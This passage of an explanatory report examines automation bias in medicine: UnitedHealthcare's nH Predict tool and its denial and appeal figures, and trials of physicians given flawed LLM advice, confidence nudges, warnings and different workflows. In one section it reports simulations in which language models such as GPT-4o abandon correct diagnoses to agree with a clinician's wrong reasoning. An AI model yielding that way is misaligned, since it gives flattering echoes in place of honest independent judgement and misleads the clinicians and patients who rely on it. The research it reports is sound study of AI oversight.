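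For a projected stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. A target that tight makes sense only as an average across many patients. A coordinator could then approve extra days for one patient, but would have to shorten other stays to compensate. Unlike the threat of a malpractice suit, such a target would penalise her for departing from the estimate even when she was right. It would also turn a forecast into almost an instruction, much as the hospital protocol did with Adam Hart's sepsis alert.

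Senate investigators found another way software might influence human reviewers. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a different system, which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. Minutes of a company committee recorded faster reviews and more denials, with the extra denials attributed to "finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". Clinicians still made the decisions. The software may have helped them do their jobs properly or drawn their attention to reasons for refusing. It is unclear which, because the minutes don't show whether the extra denials were correct.

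UnitedHealthcare said the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-hospital care, according to *Medicare Advantage plans 'intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits'* in Becker's Hospital Review. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, quotes a statement from Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, calling nH Predict "a guide" for planning care.

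### Did the tool increase denials?

Insurers' denial rates are often cited as evidence against nH Predict. The Senate investigators obtained these figures for prior authorisation, the insurer's approval before a patient enters a facility. The table gives the share of requests for skilled nursing facilities that each insurer initially denied.

| Insurer | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
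| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose ninefold as naviHealth took over more of this work. But Humana, which had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, had no such rise, and CVS denied a larger share of requests in every year. UnitedHealthcare's denials also rose steeply for inpatient rehabilitation (from 43.6% to 71.4%) and long-term acute care hospitals (from 53.7% to 83.7%), where the company says it does not use nH Predict.

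Denial rates followed a similar pattern in June 2024, when naviHealth denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing, 68% for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term acute care, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. A company-wide effort to restrict expensive care would explain this pattern better than one algorithm would. However, all of these figures concern admissions, while the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when a stay ends. The company says coordinators stopped using the tool in admission reviews in May 2023.

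### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two contract claims to continue. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the main question is whether the company kept that promise.

This question may leave out the most likely form of algorithmic influence, in which a physician signs every denial but seldom questions the cases sent to her because of the estimate. UnitedHealth would have broken its promise if software issued denials by itself, but it could argue that it kept the promise if a physician signed each one. A ruling for the company on that ground would not show that its reviewers were free of automation bias.

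Evidence about their independence may still emerge. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The company must also produce records, going back to November 2017, of how it evaluated and paid coordinators and medical directors, which could confirm or refute the reported 1% target. The court did not require it to disclose the source code or underlying data, and deferred ruling on whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

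The plaintiffs need the court's permission to represent everyone in a similar position as a class. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave them until 31 December 2026 to request it and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let the defendants amend their answer, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October, and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the schedule.

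### Appeals per 1,000 denials

Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

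Patients and providers appealed 18% of Medicare Advantage denials for skilled nursing admissions in June 2024 and won 95% of those appeals, according to the US health department's inspector general in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. For denials issued by naviHealth, the success rate was 97%. The data cover 19 insurers with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

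The table converts these percentages into numbers per 1,000 denials. It includes traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services.

| Denials | Not appealed | Appealed and reversed | Appealed and upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024 | 885 | 93 | 22 |
| Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admission, June 2024 | 820 | 171 | 9 |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 936 | 18 | 46 |

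The plaintiffs give very different figures, alleging that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. If the 0.2% refers to denials, that is two appeals per 1,000 denials. No official figure can confirm this for decisions to end a stay. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked how many patients had appealed such decisions, how many had won, and how many of the winners had soon received another notice ending their coverage.

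The plaintiffs' 90% figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. News stories and social media posts often call it nH Predict's "error rate", but it doesn't measure how often the tool's estimates or the unchallenged denials were wrong.

### Do low appeal rates show that algorithms suppress challenge?

Appeal rates do not support the idea that patients accept these denials because an algorithm's estimate seems authoritative. KFF found that the share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, while large insurers were investing in predictive tools. In traditional Medicare, which has no connection with nH Predict, the share was only 6.4% in 2022. The services differ too much for a close comparison, but appeals are evidently rare even without this tool.

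Appeals of Medicare Advantage denials already had a high success rate before UnitedHealthcare's plans began using nH Predict in July 2019. Insurers reversed 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016, according to *OIG* (2018), a summary by the American Hospital Association.

The success rate of appeals is also weak evidence about the denials nobody appealed. If those were equally likely to be wrong, about 80.7% of all denials in 2024 would have been wrong. But when the inspector general examined a sample of denials from 2019, insurers should have approved only 13% of the requests, as the Senate report notes, even though more than 80% of appeals succeeded that year. People probably appeal their strongest cases, and some win because they supply a document missing from the original request.

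The lower figure is still troubling. It implies that 130 of every 1,000 denials in 2019 were wrong. Patients and providers appealed only 75 of every 1,000 denials that year and won a little over 60 of those appeals. Even if every successful appeal corrected a wrong denial, nearly 70 wrong denials per 1,000 would have stood.

Appeals also vary by type of care. Healthcare Dive reports that about a third of denials for inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care were appealed, but only 43% and 36% of those appeals succeeded. One possible reason for the appeal rate is that a hospital waiting to discharge a patient has staff who can file the appeal and wants to free the bed. The official figures combine appeals by patients and providers, so they cannot show how often patients themselves appeal.

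Time is a more obvious obstacle to appealing than deference to an algorithm. Medicare rules require at least two days' notice before coverage of a nursing facility stay ends. A patient who wants a fast independent review must normally ask for it by noon on the day before coverage stops. She may be recovering from a stroke, or have no relative nearby to read the notice. She may not know that she can appeal, or may go home because she fears the bill if she loses. The frailest patients may also face the most denials. Insurers refused skilled nursing care to nursing home residents 40% of the time, compared with 11% for everyone else.

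The notice may not help a patient decide whether to appeal. According to a footnote in UnitedHealth's court filing, patients receive a detailed explanation of why coverage is ending only if they appeal.

An algorithm could still discourage appeals in ways these figures would not show. UnitedHealth says nH Predict also provides information to patients and families. A family told on the first day to expect about 17 days of care may anchor on that estimate and accept a denial notice on day 17 as the natural end of the stay. Researchers could test this by randomly varying whether families see the estimate and then counting questions and appeals. Independent physicians would also need to judge whether each patient still needed care, since fewer appeals would be harmless if the denials were correct.

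### Rights to a human decision and an explanation

Medicare Advantage members can appeal a refused request through five levels. The insurer first reconsiders its own decision. If it refuses again or misses its deadline, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and further appeals can reach a federal judge. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that since 1 January 2026, insurers have also had to give specific reasons when they deny prior authorisation.

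Federal guidance from February 2024 allows insurers to use AI to help predict a patient's length of stay, but requires them to base decisions about medical need on each patient's circumstances. The Senate investigators objected that the guidance did not explain how to stop the prediction from influencing the decision. They recommended that insurers' oversight committees adopt rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers.

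Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has required a physician or another qualified health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and has prohibited AI from denying, delaying or changing care based on medical necessity. An insurer's AI tool must also consider the patient's own history and circumstances instead of relying only on group data. However, the law generally cannot help Medicare Advantage patients like Lokken, even in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans. The Act also has the same weakness as UnitedHealthcare's contractual promise, since a physician can sign a denial without much independent judgement.

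The European Union's AI Act addresses that weakness more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and disregard or reverse an output. Article 86 gives a person seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under such a rule, a family could ask what part an estimate had played without having to sue and wait for a court to order disclosure.

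Neither article would necessarily cover a European version of nH Predict. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to decide who is eligible for healthcare and other essential services, but it less clearly includes a private insurer's tool for managing claims. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. European patients may therefore not yet be able to rely on either article.

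### AI on both sides of an appeal

Patients can now ask a chatbot to read a denial letter and draft an appeal. Neither KFF's figures nor the inspector general's record who used such help, so they cannot show whether it works. For skilled nursing admissions, better letters could raise the success rate only slightly, since 95% of appeals already succeed. A tool would do more good by prompting some of the 820 in every 1,000 patients who don't appeal to do so before the deadline. Patients too ill to open the notice would need someone else to use the tool for them.

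In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. Its stated aim was to make "the correct decision early in the process" and so avoid reversals. The Senate investigators suspected that the company might correct the wrong denials that people were likely to contest and leave the others in place. The documents record only discussions of such a system. But if an insurer could identify the 115 of every 1,000 denials that patients or providers would appeal, and approved those requests at the outset, it would face no appeals, and the other 885 patients would still go without the care their doctors had requested.

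## Warnings and confidence signals: trials with physicians given wrong advice

A physician who reads a plausible but wrong diagnosis from an LLM has nothing to alert her, unlike a patient who learns from a denial letter that a decision has gone against her. Software could add a general warning, the model's accuracy record or a confidence rating for each answer. Researchers have tested all three, though not always on physicians.

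### Trained physicians and planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. A random half received the recommendations unmodified. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry record from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors were expected to be able to identify them.

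Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician was in, scored the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given flawed recommendations also had a correct top diagnosis less often, by an adjusted 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

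These averages understate the harm from each error, because both groups received sound recommendations for the other three cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The effect on physicians who read a flawed recommendation was therefore probably even larger.

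### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not automation bias. A physician who read the same mistake in a colleague's note might have reached the same wrong diagnosis. The trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice, so it could not show whether physicians were more easily misled by a machine than by a colleague.

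To test whether physicians miss more errors because the advice comes from an AI, researchers would need a control group that received identical flawed recommendations but believed a human specialist had written them. If physicians caught fewer errors when they thought the advice came from an AI, the extra mistakes would be due to the source. Another group given no advice would show how often physicians make these mistakes without it.

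Gaube and colleagues ran the first kind of comparison with X-rays in *Do as AI say* (2021). Humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate than with inaccurate advice, and physicians in internal and emergency medicine performed about 38% better. The label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, which supports the objection.

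Other experiments have found that the source of advice does matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up in which all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when they thought it came from an AI. The palliative care clinicians in Bruun and colleagues' trial gave the same estimate more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier work in which people penalised machine experts more heavily than human experts with the same error rates.

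A recent simulation shows why these trials also need a group without advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, physicians gave the same diagnosis in 56.9% of cases if they could see the suggestion and in 40.4% if the researchers hid it. The difference was not statistically significant. The first figure alone would overstate how often the AI misled physicians, because many of them would have made the same mistake without seeing its suggestion.

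The objection matters more for choosing a remedy than for the patient, who is harmed either way. If physicians would have believed the same error from a colleague, reminding them that machines are fallible may not help much. They need a way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

### A traffic light beside each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

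The registry record from Lahore University of Management Sciences describes how the signal works:

1. The researchers establish ChatGPT's baseline accuracy on the medical datasets and display it above the recommendation.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation.
3. The system averages the three ratings.
4. The light is red if the average is below the baseline, orange if it is above the baseline but below 100%, and green only if it is 100%.

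With an invented baseline of 80%, the signal would work like this:

| Three confidence ratings | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 70%, 60% | 70% | Red |
| 100%, 100%, 45% | 82% | Orange |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The light is the same colour in the second and third rows, although one model's confidence was very low in the second. The numerical ratings differ, but three ratings near 82% could produce the same average as the second row, so a physician wouldn't know that two models' ratings fully supported the advice and the third was close to a rejection. The method also compares a model's success rate on a benchmark with three models' ratings of their own confidence. That comparison makes sense only if recommendations rated at 80% are right about 80% of the time, and neural networks often give wrong answers high confidence ratings.

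Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or large. This gain can't be used to estimate how much of the 14-point loss in the first trial the nudge would reverse, because the second trial used a newer model and had no group that received error-free recommendations.

Physicians saw the accuracy figure and the light together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. A higher score also does not establish that physicians were thinking more critically. A red light may have prompted some to re-examine the case, while others may have rejected the recommendation simply because the light was red. Rejecting it for that reason also improves the score when the light is right, but the physician is then deferring to the light instead of the recommendation.

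### When the light is green and the advice is wrong

Qazi and colleagues averaged confidence ratings from three models so that one overconfident model would not determine the colour. This helps only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and each of the three raters gives 100% to one-fifth of the wrong ones. If the raters err independently, all three give 100% to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the wrong recommendations, so about two get a green light. If they all give 100% to the same ones, 40 do.

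The raters are likely to share some errors with the model that gives the advice, because one of them, GPT-5.1, is that model. The other two come from different companies but probably learned from much of the same medical literature. If that literature contains a common misconception, or all three models misread an unusual case in the same way, the physician sees a green light for wrong advice and has less reason to check it than with no light.

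The trial probably understated how large this problem would be in a clinic. Its errors were planted, so GPT-5.1 was rating mistakes it had not made and might easily recognise. A model that recommends a drug because it has learned something false about the drug is more likely to endorse the recommendation when asked again. A better test would use errors the models make naturally, including some that all three raters miss.

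Research outside medicine suggests how physicians might respond when a confidence signal accompanies wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment on answering questions with AI help, people abandoned correct answers far more often when two AIs agreed on a wrong one. An AI's stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, so agreement between AIs may be more persuasive than the stated confidence of one.

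*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) points to the same weakness. Five medical experts classified images of blood cells while seeing an AI's prediction and uncertainty score. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers then added an explanation of the uncertainty. When a wrong prediction had a high uncertainty score, the explanation made the experts less confident. When the score was low, the results were mixed, and in four instances an expert became more confident because the explanation matched their own sources of uncertainty. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but confidence signals are least able to expose the errors that most need exposing, which are those the AI makes with high confidence.

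As precautions, Qazi and colleagues made a single rating of 99% enough to turn the light orange and kept the usual safety warnings on the screen even when the light is green. However, physicians may trust a green light more if it seldom appears.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A general warning takes fewer resources than three extra models and cannot wrongly indicate that the advice on a particular case is reliable. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings on a simulated diagnosis. The first had 175 university students, with an average age of 18.5, and the second and third had 198 and 243 people recruited online. None of the experiments recruited clinicians.

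Participants classified tissue samples as healthy or diseased by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI was wrong about 10 of 60 samples, always those with one mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. In the first experiment, one group read beforehand that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample the AI got wrong.

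| Experiment and information given | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: No accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: Warning, but never any AI advice | 4% | 6% |

The error rates in the first experiment fit the idea that people are more careful when they read about failures than about successes, and Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the error rate works better. But the two wordings did not differ significantly when compared directly (p = 0.997 in the second half of the AI-assisted samples). Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group without information, and only in that second half. This is reasonable evidence that stating the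 error rate helps, but weak evidence that it helps more than stating the success rate. Among earlier experiments outside medicine, one found that the wording mattered, while another found that accuracy information made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations however it was framed.

The general warning is no more dependable. It cut errors from 30% to 17% in the second experiment but only from 35% to 32% in the third, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people in the third experiment who had read the warning, those who then saw the AI's advice made eight times as many errors on these samples as those who saw no advice. Wrong advice therefore had a large effect even on people who knew it might be wrong.

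Participants also followed the AI after noticing its mistakes. In the first experiment, the group without accuracy information estimated that 22.3% of the recommendations were wrong, close to the true figure of 16.7%. They still adopted the AI's wrong answer for almost three in ten of the misleading samples. It made no significant difference whether the AI wrongly labelled samples as healthy or as diseased.

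In practice, clinicians would see a warning many times rather than once before a 14-minute task. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) suggests that people may stop noticing a repeated disclaimer, or may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Extra information about a tool may also have little effect on physicians. In *When Do Physicians Trust AI*, an experiment with written cases, such information did not significantly change their confidence in their decisions or their opinion of the tool.

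A displayed accuracy figure can also become false. If a hospital changes its scanners or starts treating different patients, a system that was right 90% of the time may get worse while the screen still shows 90%, and physicians may not notice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* describes an experiment in which a system became less reliable as 48 participants worked with it. Afterwards, only 12.5% reported noticing the decline, and only 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Trust in the system fell slightly, and so did confidence among participants who assessed each case before seeing its advice. These participants seem to have started doubting themselves, even though their unaided performance had not declined.

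### Doubts about correct advice

A warning that makes physicians question every recommendation will lead them to reject some good ones along with the bad. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both effects. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to choose drugs for 15 written cases, with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Some students saw a single recommended drug. Others saw the model's top two choices with probabilities, such as 70% for drug B and 30% for drug A. Half of each group also saw an explanation. Students divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, and the table gives the average share they put on the correct one after seeing the advice.

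| Advice shown | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| One drug, explained | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities, explained | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Without explanations, the probabilities raised students' accuracy by 7.8 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.3 points when it was right. Because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled out, and average accuracy was slightly lower with probabilities (67.7%) than without them (68.1%). With effects of this size, showing probabilities improves average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 30% of the time. With explanations, the AI would have to be wrong nearly half the time.

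Explanations also removed much of the caution that the probabilities had produced. Khanna and colleagues used how far each student's answer moved to calculate how accurate the student believed the AI to be. When the AI was wrong, students overestimated its accuracy in 63.5% of decisions if they saw unexplained probabilities and 75.8% if they saw a single unexplained recommendation. With explanations, the figures were 76.2% and 77.0%. A student who reads that drug B has a 70% chance of being right may be less open to other drugs after also reading a fluent explanation of why B is the best choice.

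Some of the benefit may have come from the probability format naming a second drug, which was sometimes the correct one. This gave students an alternative as well as a reason for doubt. Separating the two effects would require a group that saw only "70% drug B." Even so, naming a plausible alternative could be a practical way to encourage clinicians to challenge a recommendation, since it gives them something specific to consider.

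Vicente and Matute found no sign that warnings made people reject correct advice, but their task was so easy that participants could see when the AI was right. Physicians facing a difficult diagnosis can't count on that. The traffic light's overall gain of 7.6 points also doesn't show whether it lowered scores on sound recommendations. A gain of 15 points on flawed recommendations with no change on sound ones would produce about that result, as would a gain of 20 points on flawed recommendations with a loss of 5 on sound ones. If only one recommendation in ten were wrong, the traffic light would raise the average score by 1.5 points in the first case and lower it by 2.5 in the second.

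Clinicians are most likely to challenge a wrong recommendation when the signal shows low confidence in that recommendation and they can check the case themselves. A general warning does not identify which recommendation is wrong, and a high confidence rating on a wrong one discourages the checking that might have caught the error. Designers could keep the red lights for low confidence and drop the green lights for high confidence, but physicians might then read the absence of a red light as approval.

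## Who judges first and who is responsible: trials of different workflows

A hospital could change physicians' workflow instead of adding a traffic light beside a recommendation, which changes what they see but not the order of work. It could require physicians to record a diagnosis before seeing the software's, remind them who is responsible for the result, or show them two rival diagnoses and let them choose.

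### First opinion or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two workflows among 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians read the diagnoses and next steps suggested by a customised version of GPT-4 before giving their own. In the human-first group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary references. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its opinion, and kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could also show the physician's answers and its own side by side, with a critique of each diagnosis.

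Physicians in the human-first group averaged 75% on their initial answers, using only ordinary references, and 82% after seeing the AI's second opinion. The AI-first group averaged 85%. The AI alone averaged 87% (the abstract's figure of 90% appears to be the median), and neither group's final score differed significantly from that.

The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. However, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was usually right and the researchers planted no errors, so the result is little evidence of which order is safer when the advice is wrong. After physicians in the human-first group saw the AI's opinion, their scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and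 fell in 12.

The transcripts show that some physicians rarely questioned the system. In the human-first group, 14 of 43 typed nothing beyond the required input, compared with 3 of 27 in the AI-first group. All 14 still changed an answer after reading the output. One AI-first physician objected when the system described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F as having a fever, and the system corrected itself.

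The usual argument for having physicians judge first is that they will be harder to sway once they have committed to a view. The skin diagnosis experiment offered only suggestive evidence for this, and a small study suggests the opposite. Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, asked five junior endocrinologists to diagnose 82 difficult cases alone and then review the output of an AI system called PULSE. Three other junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's output with each case from the start.

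Accuracy was similar, at 48% to 56% for the physicians who went first and 45% to 62% for the others. But the final diagnoses of those who went first correlated more strongly with PULSE's, at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.75 for the others. Perhaps a physician rereading a case finds nothing new in it except the AI's answer. The groups were tiny and differed in experience, so this is only weak evidence against human-first work.

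### A second opinion that echoes the first

Asking the physician to go first can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group after the trial. In the human-first cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% in the AI-first cases, even though its instructions were to disregard the physician's answers. (The 3% is puzzling, because the AI-first physicians wrote their diagnoses after reading the AI's list, and any copying should have produced overlap there too.)

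A physician who reads such an opinion may take it as independent confirmation of her view, when the system has partly repeated that view. A human-first rule creates this risk of false confirmation by itself.

Several of the same researchers then studied the problem in simulations, reported in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026). They gave 61 published cases to 21 versions of eight models, all now superseded. Each model listed possible diagnoses alone, then after reading an expert's reasoning, and then after reading the reasoning of a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. The expert's input raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the models could copy it. The misleading input lowered the share by 5.4 points on average and by 29.8 points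 for GPT-4o.

Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with each model. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis in 100% of cases where the clinician was right and the model wrong, and in 97% of cases where the reverse was true. For the versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering, the figures were about 27% and 6%. These rates determine how much a physician can learn from winning an argument. If she and the model are equally likely to be right beforehand, then after GPT-4o switches to her diagnosis the chance that she is right is still only 51%:

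$$\frac{1.00}{1.00 + 0.97} \approx 51\%$$

With the GPT-5 versions it would be about 80%, but those versions also rejected most of the correct challenges. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports similar resistance to correction, despite its title. When asked to choose between its own earlier wrong answer and a physician's correct one, the model kept its own in about 70% of trials.

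A simple way to keep the two opinions separate is for the software to analyse the case without seeing the physician's notes and hide its answer until she has recorded hers. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's answer first when a model is highly conformist. They also found that adding a sentence in which the clinician admits she is unsure of her reasoning restored most or all of the lost accuracy in the three models they tested, without losing the benefit of expert input. Adding the sentence is easy, but a physician who is confidently wrong would see no reason to do it.

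### Who answers for the diagnosis

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) kept the order of work fixed and varied who was responsible. They analysed the answers of 96 physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam, saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their diagnosis.

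Three of the groups read a statement dividing responsibility between the physician and the AI's developers. One statement gave the physician full responsibility, and another split it equally. In the third group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no statement or reminders. The last column shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, and a smaller gap is better.

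| Arrangement | Final accuracy | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The reminder raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, which doesn't support the idea that liability alone makes doctors vigilant. Sharing responsibility equally may have lowered accuracy, but the confidence interval for that difference (−19.9 to 0.7) just includes zero. Liu and Wu suspect that physicians who shared responsibility felt less need to check, though they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

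Physicians in the reminder and equal-sharing groups agreed with the AI's advice and revised their diagnoses more often than those in the other two groups, so the reminder didn't make physicians more resistant to the AI. The reminder group ended up more accurate than the control group, while the equal-sharing group was, if anything, less accurate. The published results don't separate revisions towards correct advice from revisions towards wrong advice, so they can't show what the reminder group did better.

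The confidence results are harder to believe. Liu and Wu define the gap as the absolute difference between confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and accuracy, scored 1 or 0. The reminder group got 28.3% of its diagnoses wrong. If its physicians had been only 50% confident in those, the wrong answers alone would have added 0.14 to the average gap, more than three times the reported total of 0.040. The figures would make more sense if the researchers had compared each physician's average confidence with her overall score. A physician can have a small gap on that measure even if she was most confident about the cases she got wrong.

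The groups were small, the physicians knew which arrangement they were under, and nobody risked a lawsuit. In a hospital where overruling the AI carries a legal penalty, a reminder of responsibility might push a doctor with doubts to follow the AI. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminder might also lose its effect with repetition. It could not prevent mistakes that the physician and the AI shared, because the software moved straight on to the next case when their diagnoses matched.

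### Two diagnoses and no verdict

Most diagnostic software gives one answer and the reasons for it, so a physician who disagrees has to work out the opposing case herself. A "judicial" system presents the case for each side and leaves the decision to her.

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays, first alone and then with heat maps supporting opposing diagnoses. Accuracy on the complex cases improved significantly among experienced readers (p = 0.045), with an overall increase of 0.24, and confidence also rose. Less experienced readers benefited less, possibly because weighing two explanations demanded too much of them. The study compared each reader's first and second answers, so some of the improvement may have come from looking again. It also can't show that two diagnoses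 work better than one recommendation.

In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) planned a later study to make that comparison. Medical students and clinicians would see five cases with a single recommendation, then five with rival diagnoses. In the "Alternative" version, one system presents both diagnoses. In the "Antagonist" version, two systems each give the arguments for one. Participants would also rate statements about their own independence, including whether they found it easy to ignore the system's advice, which few studies of reliance ask. The researchers were still collecting data when they published the plan, and no results appear to have come out since. They acknowledge that because everyone sees the single recommendations first, practice could make the rival-diagnosis format look more effective than it is.

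The design is risky because at least one of the two arguments must favour a wrong diagnosis, and the plan calls for both to be persuasive. Lay people in the skin experiment followed fluent explanations of wrong diagnoses. An inexperienced physician may be no better at choosing between two fluent explanations than at judging one. If neither argument favours the correct diagnosis, the format could also draw the physician's attention away from it.

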